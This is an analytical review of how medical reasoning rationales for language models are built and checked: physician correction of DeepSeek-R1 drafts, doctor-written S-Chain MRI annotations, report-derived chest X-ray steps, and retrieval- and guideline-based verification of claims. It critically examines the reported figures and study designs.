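Ding, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Human-Verified Clinical Reasoning Dataset via a Human-LLM Hybrid Pipeline*, had doctors correct machine drafts. They worked with Chinese-language exam questions that had no images, in five stages:

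1. Expansion: DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning, explained the options of 3,621 multiple-choice questions. The team then used facts from these explanations to generate new questions, which DeepSeek-R1 also answered. An explanation of what a drug treats could lead to a question about who should not take it. This produced about 36,210 questions.
2. First human review: practising physicians and advanced trainees gave each question and answer a 1 if the answer was relevant, correct and sufficiently complete, and a 0 otherwise.
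3. Re-answering: DeepSeek-R1 tried each question again, up to five times, without seeing the edited explanation.
4. Panel review: if DeepSeek-R1 failed all five times, at least two licensed experts examined the question and scored its explanation on five criteria.
5. Consensus: a question stayed in the collection only if at least two experts agreed on its answer and wording.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
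| Questions after expansion | 36,213 |
| Passed the first human review | 34,062 |
| Failed all five re-answers | 1,991 |
| Explanations in the final inspection | 32,071 |
| – left unchanged | 25,989 (81%) |
| – modified | 5,258 (16%) |
| – discarded | 824 (3%) |

Experts changed or rejected almost one in five explanations, even though the first review had already removed about 2,150 questions. This is good evidence that drafts from a strong model still need checking. It is less clear how serious the faults were, because the count does not distinguish a corrected dose from a reworded sentence.

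### DeepSeek-R1 as author and examiner

DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations, supplied the answers to the new questions, and then took the test meant to expose bad ones. As with other kinds of self-review, if the model repeats a mistake, the mistake passes on the first attempt and only the human reviewers can catch it.

Ding and colleagues call the five-attempt rule "a stringent filter", but each extra attempt makes it easier to pass. Suppose a question is so badly worded that the model can only guess among five options. Its chance of matching the recorded answer at least once is:

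1 − (4/5)⁵ = 67%

With four options, the chance is 76%, so most such questions would never reach the panel. A single attempt would send 75–80% of them there, but it would also send more sound questions that the model happened to get wrong.

The 1,991 failed questions seem to have been dropped, although in the described procedure the panel repairs them. Subtracting them from the 34,062 questions that passed the first review gives exactly 32,071, the number of explanations in the final inspection. If they were dropped, the collection contains only questions that DeepSeek-R1 could answer at least once in five attempts and leaves out the cases where doctors' reasoning would have added most.

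### What the reviewers scored

The rubric has five criteria, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points. The 2025 paper shows the scores only in a chart, but a later paper by the same team, *SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026), gives percentages for a larger collection.

| Criterion | What it covers | Scores in the larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Medical correctness | Whether the medicine is right | 0 points: 0.44% |
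| Reasoning structure | Whether the steps form a coherent argument | 1 point: 94.2%; 0 points: 5.8% |
| Information sufficiency | Whether anything essential is missing | 1 point: 94.6%; 0 points: 5.4% |
| Terminology clarity | Whether the terms are correct and clear | 2 points: 92.1% |
| Clinical utility | Whether the explanation is useful in practice | 2 points: 96.4% |

The percentages in the second and third rows add up to 100, so no explanation received full marks for structure or sufficiency. Yet reviewers left 81% of the explanations unchanged, so "unchanged" must mean "good enough to keep". A model trained on this collection therefore learns from arguments that the reviewers rated as middling. Reviewers may also have treated 1 as the normal score for these two criteria, in which case the scores would barely reflect differences in quality.

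The rubric covers omissions, which many automatic filters don't check for. It has no criterion for faithfulness. It also doesn't score relevance separately, so a true but useless sentence would lower the total only if a reviewer thought it harmed structure or clinical utility.

The larger collection's figures are not independent evidence, although it appears to repeat the first study on ten times as much material. It began with 362,130 candidates and contained 320,710 explanations, exactly ten times the first study's 36,213 and 32,071. The shares of unchanged, revised and removed explanations are also the same in both, as is the 6.4% of questions that failed five times. A fresh review would be unlikely to reproduce all these figures, and Ding and colleagues don't explain the match.

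The reported workload is also hard to believe. At least two clinicians approved each of the 311,088 explanations in the final set, and 160 physicians did the work in two months. That comes to about 3,900 approvals per physician, or more than 60 a day without a day off. Nearly half of the physicians were residents in their first or second year, and another 43% were more senior residents. A doctor who spends a few minutes on each text can notice a wrong drug or an absurd conclusion, but has little time to look anything up.

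### The missing training results

The introduction to the 2025 paper says that models trained on the reviewed explanations outperformed models trained on unreviewed data, both in accuracy and in experts' ratings of their reasoning. However, the section meant for these results, "Baseline Model Performance and Utility of the Dataset", contains only a heading.

The later paper does report training results, but on a different question. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open general-purpose model, on the reviewed explanations together with material on safety and ethics. Average accuracy on Chinese medical exams rose from 77.7% to 78.3%, and further training with rewards raised it to 79.6%. Senior clinicians and a pharmacist also rated the final model's answers to 30 medication cases as safer and more useful than those of junior doctors.

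None of this isolates the doctors' contribution, because no comparison model was trained on the unreviewed drafts. A simple experiment would be to train one copy of the model on DeepSeek-R1's original explanations and another on the corrected ones, using the same questions. Any difference in exam scores might be small, because 81% of the explanations would be identical. A more sensitive test would be to have experts compare the two models' explanations without knowing which model wrote each.

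### One expert, 2,000 rationales

Doctors can also check only a sample of the explanations. *Think Before You Locate* (November 2026) describes 182,573 rationales for finding a region in a series of medical images, such as a nodule that is new since the last scan. One model drafted each rationale, and a second model, which was shown the correct box, rewrote it. One medical expert then read 2,000 of them and judged whether they were clinically plausible, matched the images and task, and fitted the target region.

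The expert accepted 1,965 of the 2,000 sampled rationales, or 98.25%. The other 35 had minor to moderate errors in their reasoning. Their boxes were all correct, as expected, because software had already discarded every rationale whose final box differed from the recorded one. If the sample was representative, this expert would have rejected about 3,200 rationales in the full collection.

It would be a mistake to conclude that these rationales are better than DeepSeek-R1's exam explanations because 98% is more than 81%. The two figures count different things. The 81% is the share that needed no edits, while an auditor who only accepts or rejects may well accept a text that an editor would improve. The exam collection alone yields three different "acceptance rates":

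| What counts as accepted | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, with or without edits | 31,247 ÷ 32,071 | 97% |
| Kept without edits | 25,989 ÷ 32,071 | 81% |
| Kept without edits, out of all generated questions | 25,989 ÷ 36,213 | 72% |

Two experts had to agree on the exam explanations, whereas the audit had a single reader, whose specialty the researchers did not record. Their 95% interval of 97.6% to 98.7% accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility that the reader was lenient, which a second reader could have revealed. The researchers acknowledge that the audit is not clinical validation by several specialists.

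The rationales' style may also have made them more persuasive. The second model was instructed to act as if it did not know the answer, to include one or two self-checks, and not to mention the box. The rationales therefore read like a radiologist hesitating before deciding, although the model had the answer from the start. An expert can check whether the final reasoning fits the image, but not whether the hesitation was real.

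These largely unreviewed rationales still improved the models that learned from them. The researchers trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, one on boxes alone and the other on rationales followed by boxes. They scored the predicted boxes by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover ÷ total area that the two boxes cover

Identical boxes score 100% and boxes that don't touch score 0.

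| Task | Boxes only | Rationales and boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Find a change between aligned scans | 66.8% | 82.9% |
| Find a change between unaligned scans | 66.6% | 81.3% |
| Follow an object through a series | 58.3% | 64.8% |
| Match a region across views | 56.2% | 54.0% |
| Match a small patch | 92.7% | 90.2% |
| Find a region from a description | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| All eight tasks | 71.4% | 75.0% |

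Rationales helped most when the model had to compare images before placing the box. They slightly hurt performance on three tasks, two of which seem to depend mostly on matching appearances. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the two runs differed in batch size and in how the researchers chose the final version, and neither was repeated.

The trained model used the rationales it wrote. Making it answer without writing a rationale first lowered the average IoU by 2.9 points, and giving it a rationale from another task lowered it by 12.2. The second drop partly reflects how strange the mismatched text was, so it doesn't establish that the model's own rationales are faithful.

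### How doctors built S-Chain

In S-Chain, the doctors wrote the reasoning. Le-Duc and colleagues took brain MRI scans from a public collection used in research on Alzheimer's disease. Three doctors from different institutions chose individual slices and completed four steps for each:

1. Draw boxes around the regions that matter, such as the area near the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory.
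2. Describe what is visible there, such as shrinkage or widened fluid spaces.
3. Grade it on standard scales. One of these, the Scheltens scale, runs from 0 for a normal hippocampal region to 4 for severe shrinkage, and a slightly widened cleft beside the hippocampus scores 1.
4. Give the diagnosis: no dementia, mild dementia or moderate dementia.

A model trained on these examples writes out all four steps in order, with the box coordinates as text. This format addresses the complaint that free text has no link to the image, because a reader who doubts that the hippocampus has shrunk can look inside the box.

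The doctors worked independently at first, and an annotation stayed only if at least two of them agreed. Le-Duc and colleagues report "100% inter-annotator agreement" for the final labels, but the rule guarantees this figure by removing every annotation without a majority. How often the doctors agreed before the removals would be more informative. The rule also makes the collection easier than ordinary practice, where doctors have to decide about ambiguous scans too.

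The result is 12,325 annotated slices. Machine translations of the questions and answers into 15 other languages, checked by professional linguists, brought the total to more than 700,000 question–answer pairs. The translations add no new medical observations, so the evidence on reasoning comes from the original slices.

### What the doctors' steps added

Le-Duc and colleagues trained several models in three ways: on the diagnosis alone, on the doctors' four steps, and on steps written by GPT-4.1. They report that training on the doctors' steps made medical models 10 to 15 points more accurate than training on the diagnosis alone, and 4 to 5 points more accurate than training on GPT-4.1's steps. They also tested supplying passages from a collection based on medical literature. The next table gives diagnostic accuracy.

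| Model | Diagnosis only | Doctors' steps | Diagnosis and passages | Doctors' steps and passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExGra-Med (medical) | 49.4% | 60.4% | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA-Med (medical) | 46.8% | 55.7% | 50.8% | 59.5% |
| MedGemma (medical) | 45.9% | 59.4% | 47.6% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 50.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% | 60.8% |
| InternVL2.5 | 50.5% | 53.4% | 52.3% | 58.3% |

The three medical models in the table gained 8.9 to 13.5 points from the doctors' steps, but the two general models gained only 4.5 and 2.9. For Qwen2.5-VL, the passages alone helped almost as much as the doctors' steps did. Even the best result, 64.8%, is far too low for clinical use.

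If the doctors' steps beat training on the diagnosis alone by 10 to 15 points and beat GPT-4.1's steps by 4 to 5, then GPT-4.1's steps must also have helped, by at least half as much as the doctors' steps did.

The doctors' advantage was much clearer in the intermediate steps. ExGra-Med's boxes had an average IoU of 25.3% after training on the doctors' steps and 4.3% after training on GPT-4.1's. LLaVA-Med's figures were 23.3% and 4.2%. An IoU of 25% is modest, because two boxes of equal size reach it when the overlap covers 40% of each box. The models' descriptions were also closer to the doctors' wording, but this is weaker evidence because models trained on the doctors' notes had learned their writing style.

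The comparison did not test GPT-4.1 at its best. The model was given the correct diagnosis and asked to name the "disease area", then describe "this lesion", then grade it, with each answer serving as a hint for the next. The instructions included no worked examples and did not explain the grading scales. The phrase "this lesion" implies that a lesion exists, which may have encouraged GPT-4.1 to invent findings such as the frontal lesion. When it placed a box wrongly, its later answers built on the mistake.

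The 4-to-5-point advantage therefore comes from comparing three doctors with one 2025 model under a poor prompt. A newer model given the grading guide and several annotated scans might do better. The experiment is still a reason for caution about synthetic rationales made this way, since many developers have used similar prompts.

### Correct, shuffled and missing boxes

Le-Duc and colleagues tested whether the boxes mattered by changing them in ExGra-Med's training data while leaving the descriptions, grades and diagnoses unchanged.

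| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 49.4% |
| All four steps, correct boxes | 60.4% |
| All four steps, boxes from other images | 55.4% |
| Descriptions, grades and diagnosis, no boxes | 44.4% |

They conclude that accurate boxes are critical. But boxes from the wrong images improved the score by 11 points over no boxes, and correct boxes added only 5 more. The wrong boxes may have been roughly right, since brains have similar layouts and a box around one person's hippocampus often falls near another's. Writing coordinates first may also help the model even when they are inaccurate. Testing boxes placed at random inside the brain would help distinguish these explanations.

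More surprisingly, the last row shows that training with doctors' descriptions but no boxes produced a worse model than training on the diagnosis alone. Expert text alone is evidently not enough to improve the model, at least in this collection.

A second set of experiments left the training alone and gave ExGra-Med some of the correct steps at the time of the test.

| Supplied at the test | Accuracy |
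|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% |
| Correct boxes, as coordinates in the text | 62% |
| Correct boxes, drawn on the image | 73% |
| Correct boxes in the text and the doctors' descriptions | 99% |

Correct coordinates barely helped. Le-Duc and colleagues observe that the model often mentioned anatomical terms but made little use of the coordinates, so a rationale can contain a correct box and still describe something else. Drawing the same box on the image raised accuracy by 11 points more. This is useful when a radiologist can mark the region before asking a question, but a system working alone would have to find the region.

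### An alignment loss

Le-Duc and colleagues also tried to make the model's descriptions depend more on the marked region. A model represents each small patch of an image, and each piece of text, as a list of numbers, and it is possible to measure how similar two lists are. During training, they added a penalty:

penalty = max(0, *m* + average similarity to patches outside the box − average similarity to patches inside the box)

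The first similarity is between the description and the rest of the image, and the second is between the description and the region. The margin *m* sets how much larger the second must be. For example, if *m* is 0.2 and the similarity is 0.4 for the rest of the image and 0.5 for the region, the penalty is 0.1. It disappears once the region's similarity reaches 0.6.

A second penalty makes the representations of descriptions more similar when they share a diagnosis and less similar when they don't. With both penalties, ExGra-Med's accuracy rose from 60.4% to 62.5%, a gain Le-Duc and colleagues call modest. The gain may not come from better grounding, because the second penalty teaches the model to build the diagnosis into its description, which could raise accuracy even if the model didn't use the box. Testing each penalty separately would show whether better grounding contributed.

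### Nine patients and a 99% score

S-Chain's 12,325 slices come from only 64 patients, and the 1,542 test slices come from nine. No patient appears in both the training and the test data, which avoids the leakage found in VQA-RAD. But slices from one brain look alike, so a model that is wrong on one slice may be wrong on most of that patient's slices.

The average test patient accounts for about 171 slices, or 11% of the test set. A gain of 11 points, such as ExGra-Med's from the doctors' steps, could therefore come from doing better on a single patient. The 4-to-5-point advantage over GPT-4.1's steps is equivalent to less than half of one patient's slices. The consistent direction across five models is reassuring, but all five were tested on the same nine patients. Testing on new patients would be far more informative than testing on more slices from these nine.

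The mix of diagnoses also differs between the training and test sets. Moderate dementia accounts for 13% of the training slices, from eight patients, and 36% of the test slices, from five. Le-Duc and colleagues chose the test proportions to resemble those in clinical studies of dementia, but the scores therefore depend heavily on a group that was uncommon in the training data.

Le-Duc and colleagues take the 99% result as a sign that the diagnosis becomes almost trivial once the reasoning is correct. It may instead mean that the descriptions nearly state the diagnosis. If doctors consistently write "no atrophy" for healthy patients and "severe atrophy" for those with moderate dementia, the model only needs to learn which phrase goes with which label. ClinHallu's reference texts raised the same problem.

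Some details support this reading. According to the paper's annotation guide, doctors diagnose Alzheimer's disease mainly from symptoms and cognitive tests, with scans as supporting evidence. Two people with similar shrinkage can function very differently, so an accurate description of one slice shouldn't predict the diagnosis 99% of the time. The paper also says that slices from the same patient can have different labels, such as no dementia on one and mild dementia on another. Because dementia is a condition of a person, these labels seem to be based on how each slice looks.

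If the doctors knew the patient's recorded diagnosis when they wrote their notes, which is similar to giving GPT-4.1 the answer, they may also have described what they expected to see. A second group of doctors could describe the slices without being given any diagnosis. Supplying their descriptions to the model would show how much of the 99% remains.

S-Chain also covers only one disease, and its four steps always run in the same order. Le-Duc and colleagues acknowledge that real clinical reasoning is less linear. A doctor who saw an unexpected tumour at step two would abandon the dementia scales, but the format does not allow this.

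### Step-CoT: doctors' reports, a model's steps

In *Step-CoT* (March 2026), Fan, Ou and colleagues combined the two designs. They collected 10,068 chest X-rays with the reports radiologists had written during their normal work. DeepSeek-R1 read each report and filled in seven steps: whether there is an abnormal light or dark area, how it is distributed, its pattern, its location, its shape and edges, its effects on nearby structures, and the diagnosis. Each step has a multiple-choice answer and a short explanation. One board-certified physician then checked the labels.

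The medical observations come from doctors, and the model only has to reorganise them. This should produce fewer invented findings than asking a model to interpret the image. But a report may not cover all seven steps. DeepSeek-R1 was instructed to infer missing answers from other information if possible, so some steps may contain the model's guesses.

Converting a report into an explanation of an image can also introduce a fault. In a published example, the explanation for a normal X-ray is that "the report explicitly states" that there is no abnormality, even though the instructions discouraged this wording. This is true of the radiologist's report, but a model that learned to write such sentences would cite a report it had never received.

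Fan and colleagues trained six existing image models with and without the intermediate steps. The table gives diagnostic accuracy and sensitivity (the share of true cases of a condition that a model detects).

| Model | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Sensitivity with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | 56.2% | 65.5% | 10.1% |
| FLAVA | 62.5% | 67.1% | 10.9% |
| CLIP | 64.7% | 69.2% | 12.0% |
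| BLIP | 66.4% | 71.0% | 17.2% |
| ALBEF | 68.1% | 72.0% | 18.5% |
| BiomedCLIP (medical) | 69.3% | 73.1% | 21.7% |

Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 9.3 points, but 1,019 of the 1,518 test X-rays are normal, so a program that always answered "normal" would be right 67.1% of the time. VisualBERT scored below that even with the steps, and FLAVA only matched it. Sensitivity rose by about 2 points and stayed very low. If sensitivity here is the average over the nine possible diagnoses, always answering "normal" would score 11%.

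A model that Fan and colleagues designed for this collection did better, with 78.3% accuracy and 46.0% sensitivity. Its memory carries information from each step to the next, and removing that memory lowered accuracy to 65.5%. A smaller version trained to imitate the full model reached 77.5% accuracy.

The steps also helped on 985 X-rays from another collection, each showing one of eight conditions. The six existing models gained 5.2 to 7.3 points. This result is more convincing because guessing "normal" couldn't help there. Even with these gains, accuracy was between 32% and 40%.

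These models choose an option at each step and do not write explanations. The gains are therefore evidence for teaching intermediate findings, such as "lower lobe" or "well defined", but not for the sentences DeepSeek-R1 wrote to justify those findings.

Fan and colleagues also compared their larger model with clinicians on 200 cases. The model scored higher on the diagnosis (79.8% against 73.1%) and on the first step, deciding whether there is an abnormal area (88.5% against 72.1%). The clinicians scored higher on assessing effects on nearby structures (91.0% against 75.2%).

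DeepSeek-R1 produced the answer key from the reports, and the tested model had trained on thousands of labels made the same way. It had learned, for instance, whether an old scar counts as an abnormal area, while the clinicians had to decide for themselves. Some of the clinicians' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the key. To test this, several radiologists could label the 200 images independently and use their consensus to score both the model and the clinicians.

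### What expert annotation costs

Le-Duc and colleagues estimate that S-Chain took about 2,100 hours of expert labour. Doctors contributed only about 600 of those hours. Linguists contributed the other 1,500, spending 100 hours on each of the 15 added languages.

The 600-hour figure is an estimate, and probably too low. Le-Duc and colleagues assume five minutes per slice, which comes to 1,000 hours for 12,000 slices. If all three doctors annotated every slice independently, as the described procedure implies, the total would be about 3,000 hours.

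Machine rationales take far less time to produce than rationales written by doctors. The 182,573 rationales in *Think Before You Locate* took about 2,500 hours of computing on specialised chips, or roughly 50 seconds each. If each took five minutes to write, a doctor would need about 15,200 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. Reading them would be faster than writing them, but a careful reader would still have to look at every image.

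This difference in effort is a reason to have doctors correct drafts, and the few thousand edits in the exam collection suggest that correction catches real faults. The edits don't show how often clinicians overlook errors in a fluent draft, and correction saves less effort if each draft needs two careful readers. Doctors' time could also be better used by covering more patients. Annotating ten slices from each of 1,200 patients would take about as long as annotating S-Chain's 12,000 slices from 64 patients, and would give a model far more varied examples.

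None of these collections includes a direct comparison of the two designs. Such a comparison would divide a fixed number of doctors' hours between writing explanations for some images and correcting drafts for others, train one model on each set, and have other doctors grade the explanations the models produce for new patients.

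## Checking statements against medical sources

A model reviewer can share the writer's mistakes, and doctors' time is expensive. Medical literature is cheap to search, and it doesn't depend on the model that wrote the rationale. The usual way to check a rationale against it has four steps:

1. Split the rationale into claims that each state one thing.
2. Search textbooks, guidelines or research abstracts for passages about each claim.
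3. Decide whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or don't address it.
4. Keep supported claims and correct or delete contradicted ones. If the passages don't address a claim, search again, delete it or abstain, which means declining to answer.

Models usually do the splitting and judging. CuraView applies a similar procedure to the patient's own record.

### A rationale checked claim by claim

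Suppose a man has just been diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. His eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, is 22; a healthy value is about 90 or more. Someone asks a model whether the man should start metformin, and it writes: "Yes. Metformin is a standard first drug for type 2 diabetes, so it suits this patient. It often causes weight gain, but his chest X-ray is normal."

| Claim | What the sources contain | Verdict | Action |
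|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin is a standard first drug for type 2 diabetes | Guidelines recommend it as an early treatment | Supported | Keep |
| Metformin suits this patient | Prescribing information rules it out when the eGFR is below 30 | Contradicted | Change the answer to "no" |
| Metformin often causes weight gain | Weight usually stays stable or falls slightly | Contradicted | Correct or delete |
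| His chest X-ray is normal | Nothing about this man's X-ray | Not addressed | Delete, or ask someone who can see the film |

Metformin is suitable for most people with type 2 diabetes, but not for this man, whose eGFR is 22. Whether the check catches the error depends on how the software words the claim. If it searches for "metformin suits people with type 2 diabetes", most sources will support the claim. To catch the error, it has to search for "metformin suits a man with type 2 diabetes and an eGFR of 22", even though the rationale never mentions his kidneys.

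Software often drops such conditions. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence advising patients to see a specialist if their tests are rare or uncommon. FActScore, an older splitting method, reduced part of it to "They may recommend that you see a specialist", which omits the condition and doesn't say who "they" are.

The splitting method also has a large effect on the final score. Huang and colleagues checked 300 answers that a model had rewritten from doctors' replies on an internet forum. When GPT-4o judged each claim from its own knowledge, it marked 32% of claims true after FActScore's splitting, 70% after Huang and colleagues' own method and 82% after a third method. The score also depended on the source used for checking. With the same splitting method, 63% of claims passed against retrieved medical texts and 93% against the original doctors'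 replies.

The score against medical texts was low partly because the verdict had to be true or false. If the search found nothing useful, a true claim could count as false. A "not addressed" verdict would distinguish a failed search from a medical error.

### Passages that miss the point

Searches often fail to find the information a good answer needs. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system retrieves passages and gives them to a model before it answers. Eighteen medical experts judged the top 16 passages for each of 200 questions. Only 21.8% of the passages contained information needed for a good answer, and for 31% of the questions none did. When GPT-4o was given the passages, the share of its responses that experts rated factual fell from 68% to 62%.

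A model can also cite a real source that doesn't address its claim. In one response, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose but had not examined which dose was safest.

The researchers then trained a filter on the experts' judgements and had models write better search queries. This helped weaker models, but 36% of the passages that one model cited were still irrelevant. These queries can also repeat the model's mistake. In one child's case, the model's first guess was parvovirus, so it searched for evidence about that and never found the passages on ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis. GPT-5.4, one of the two strongest models tested, did slightly better without retrieval.

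### VeReaFine

Phasook, Pitijaroonpong and colleagues (2025), in *VeReaFine*, tried to solve this problem by having a model check the passages as well as the answer. Their system works as follows:

1. A search model with 410 million parameters finds ten passages, and a larger one with 2 billion parameters puts them in order of relevance.
2. The verifier, an 8-billion-parameter medical model called MedReason-8B, keeps the relevant passages and discards the rest.
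3. If the kept passages aren't enough to answer the question, the verifier writes a new query naming the missing evidence. The search can run for up to three rounds, and the kept passages accumulate.
4. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, drafts an answer from these passages alone.
5. The verifier labels each claim in the draft as supported or unsupported. If any are unsupported, Qwen2.5-7B revises the draft.

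The paper's description of the algorithm allows one revision, while its experimental section mentions a limit of two iterations.

The test used 500 questions written or selected by experts for a 2025 competition. In "inverse" questions, the system is given a wrong answer or a faulty chain of reasoning and must identify what is wrong with it. Multi-hop questions require several steps. The main score, recall, measures how much of the reference answer's meaning the system's answer covers. The first four rows of the table give the 75th percentile, the level that the best quarter of answers reached.

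| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B alone | VeReaFine | M1-32B, a larger medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.168 | 0.269 | 0.338 |
| Short answer, inverse | 0.358 | 0.559 | 0.539 |
| Multi-hop | 0.236 | 0.394 | 0.396 |
| Multi-hop, inverse | 0.387 | 0.475 | 0.387 |
| Reasoning steps identified, multi-hop inverse | 0.508 | 0.751 | 0.826 |

VeReaFine beat Qwen2.5-7B on every measure. On most measures, it also came close to or beat a model more than four times the size of the one that writes its answers. The recall gains range from 23% to 67%, although the paper's introduction gives 60–100%.

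The experiment can't show how much the verification contributed. The competition allowed only three submissions, so Phasook and colleagues could not also test retrieval without the verifier. Giving Qwen2.5-7B the retrieved passages might have produced much of the gain. Recall also measures only how much of the reference answer a response covers, not how many claims it invents. The paper does not report how many unsupported claims the verifier found or how many remained after revision.

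Phasook and colleagues argue that extra rounds can't make an answer less factual, but they assume that the verifier's corrections never do more harm than good. In other systems, model reviewers have replaced sound rationales with wrong ones. VeReaFine's verifier also chooses the evidence and later judges the answer against it. If it keeps a misleading passage, it may approve a false claim that the passage supports.

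### Stating that the evidence is insufficient

*MedTrust-RAG* (Ning, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also uses up to three rounds of searching, but its verifier writes the reasoning itself. The verifier must either attach a citation to each statement or report that the evidence is insufficient and describe what is missing. That description guides the next search. A second model answers from the cited reasoning.

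They also trained the verifier on pairs of good and bad responses to prefer the good ones. Each bad response had one of four faults: reasoning that the passages didn't support, missing information, refusal despite good evidence, or citation of the wrong document.

Unlike Phasook and colleagues, they tested the parts separately. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of multiple-choice questions.

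| Version | MedMCQA | MedQA | MMLU-Med |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 57.5 | 62.3 | 72.4 |
| Without the preference training | 55.2 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| Without repeated searching | 56.1 | 60.8 | 69.0 |
| Without either | 54.1 | 57.2 | 67.7 |

Both parts helped, but the training helped more. On MedQA, the training also cut the rate of faulty reasoning, meaning statements that don't follow from the documents they cite, from 57.9% to 43.0%. Citing the wrong document when another retrieved one would have supported the statement was rare, at 0.6%, so better matching of citations to statements would fix few of the remaining faults.

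The model that measured these faults also helped build the training examples, so the verifier may have partly learned to produce output that this model accepts. Even after training, the fault rate is too high for readers to trust a statement just because it has a citation. If all three searches fail, the system answers from the model's own memory, so the questions with the weakest evidence are checked the least. A system meant for clinicians could show them the verifier's refusal instead.

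Khan, Rodriguez and Queudot (2026), in *Reason and Verify*, had Llama-3-8B write a rationale from five retrieved abstracts before answering. This raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.8% on yes/no questions from BioASQ and from 70.0% to 73.0% on PubMedQA. GPT-4o then sorted each statement in the rationale into one of eight categories, four called correct and four incorrect:

faithfulness score = statements in a correct category ÷ all statements

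The labels come after the answer and don't change it, so the gains in accuracy come from writing the rationale, not from verifying it. The score also doesn't measure faithfulness as defined earlier, and it measures grounding imperfectly, because one of the "correct" categories includes right conclusions whose cited documents don't support them. This is the fault that a source check should catch.

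In a pilot with four examples, GPT-4o's scores averaged 0.94, while two human annotators' scores averaged 0.85 and 0.65. The annotators specialized in language technology, not medicine, and four examples are far too few to measure how lenient GPT-4o is.

### Building a rationale from a knowledge graph

Developers can also consult a medical source before writing a rationale. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between concepts, such as a disease and its symptoms. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *MedReason*, used one to produce training rationales, including those that VeReaFine's verifier learned from:

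1. GPT-4o picks out the medical concepts in a question and its correct answer.
2. Software matches each concept to an entry in the graph, using an exact match if there is one and otherwise a close match in meaning. If neither exists, GPT-4o chooses an entry.
3. Software finds the shortest paths between the question's concepts and the answer's, and GPT-4o keeps up to three relevant paths for each pair.
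4. GPT-4o writes a rationale from the paths, with the correct answer in view.
5. GPT-4o tries to answer the question from the rationale. If it fails, the researchers discard the rationale.

One path links difficulty walking to ataxia (poor coordination), and ataxia to medulloblastoma, a brain tumour. The procedure kept 32,682 of about 45,000 rationales.

Training Llama-3.1-8B on these rationales raised its average accuracy over eight tests from 45.8% to 51.2%. Training it on an earlier collection, which GPT-4o wrote without a graph, raised the average to 49.9%. The collections also differ in size and questions, so the graph may not be the cause of the difference. Doctors in seven specialties compared pairs of rationales from the two collections and preferred the new ones overall in every specialty. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many of the preferred rationales contain errors.

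A path in the graph shows that two concepts are related, but that relation may not explain this patient's illness. Difficulty walking has many causes, and the software searched only for paths to an answer it already had. Matching terms to the graph can also lose detail. For example, "bilateral optic disc swelling" became "Abnormality of the optic disc". After GPT-4o writes the text, no step checks its claims against the graph. The last step filters rationales only by the answers they lead to.

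### Checking only when the model abstains

Searching for every claim takes time and brings in irrelevant passages. Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, a study by Microsoft Research and the Indian Institute of Technology Jammu, proposes consulting a source only when the model is unsure:

1. The model writes out its reasoning about all the options in a multiple-choice question without choosing one.
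2. It then judges each option separately from that reasoning, as true, false or unknown.
3. If it answers "unknown" for any option, software looks up the option's terms in SNOMED CT, a standard medical ontology, or organised vocabulary, with definitions and synonyms.
4. The model judges all the question's options again with the definitions added.

GPT-5.5 correctly answered 92.5% of 1,000 questions from the MedReason collection, up from 82.9%. It correctly judged 96.2% of the individual answer options, up from 92.0%.

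Abstentions came with lower self-reported confidence, so they weren't random. But they caught only a minority of the errors. GPT-5.5 answered "unknown" for 95 options and gave a wrong verdict on about 225 others. A system that looks things up only after an abstention can't help with a confident mistake unless another option in the same question triggers the search.

The reported gains are also too large for the procedure described. DeepSeek-R1, the other model tested, abstained on only 14 options, and each question has four options, so the second round should have reconsidered at most 56. Yet accuracy rose by 2.3 points on 3,996 options, which is a net gain of about 92 correct answers. Either the second round changed answers to questions on which the model had not abstained, or the figures come from different runs.

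The definitions may not be the main cause of the improvement either. According to the paper's text, the model judges options one at a time in both rounds, but the printed second-round instructions tell it to compare all the options and mark exactly one as true. That makes the task easier even without a medical source.

Ranjan and colleagues tested a second round without SNOMED CT, and accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. But that test used 100 questions, and only those with an abstention, probably about ten, went to the second round. A better control would run the second round on all 1,000 questions with the same instructions and no definitions.

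Some of the retrieved definitions were useless. For a question about positioning a patient for an X-ray, the software returned a dental term, which GPT-5.5 identified as irrelevant and did not use. GPT-5.5 correctly resolved 59 abstentions with a plausible definition, but it referred to the definition in only 14 of them.

The study scored only the verdicts on options. Nobody checked whether the written reasoning was true, relevant or complete.

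### Scoring each step against guidelines

A process reward model scores each step of a rationale by how likely it is to be correct. In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) trained one to use medical sources. For each training question, a model wrote 16 rationales, and software retrieved passages from guidelines, textbooks and other references. Gemini 2.0 Flash, given the passages and the correct answer, labelled each step right or wrong. An 8-billion-parameter model then learned to predict these labels from the question, the passages and the rationale, without the correct answer.

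A rationale's score is the score of its weakest step:

rationale score = lowest of its step scores

A rationale gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, because one false step can ruin an argument. If three steps score 0.9, 0.95 and 0.2, the rationale scores 0.2. To answer a new question, a model writes 64 rationales, and the system adds up the rationale scores for each answer and chooses the answer with the highest total.

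In one example, the first four steps correctly discussed a pregnancy with too much amniotic fluid. The fifth gave a blockage in the baby's urethra as a possible cause. But a retrieved passage showed that such a blockage leads to too little fluid, and the scores fell sharply from the fifth step onwards.

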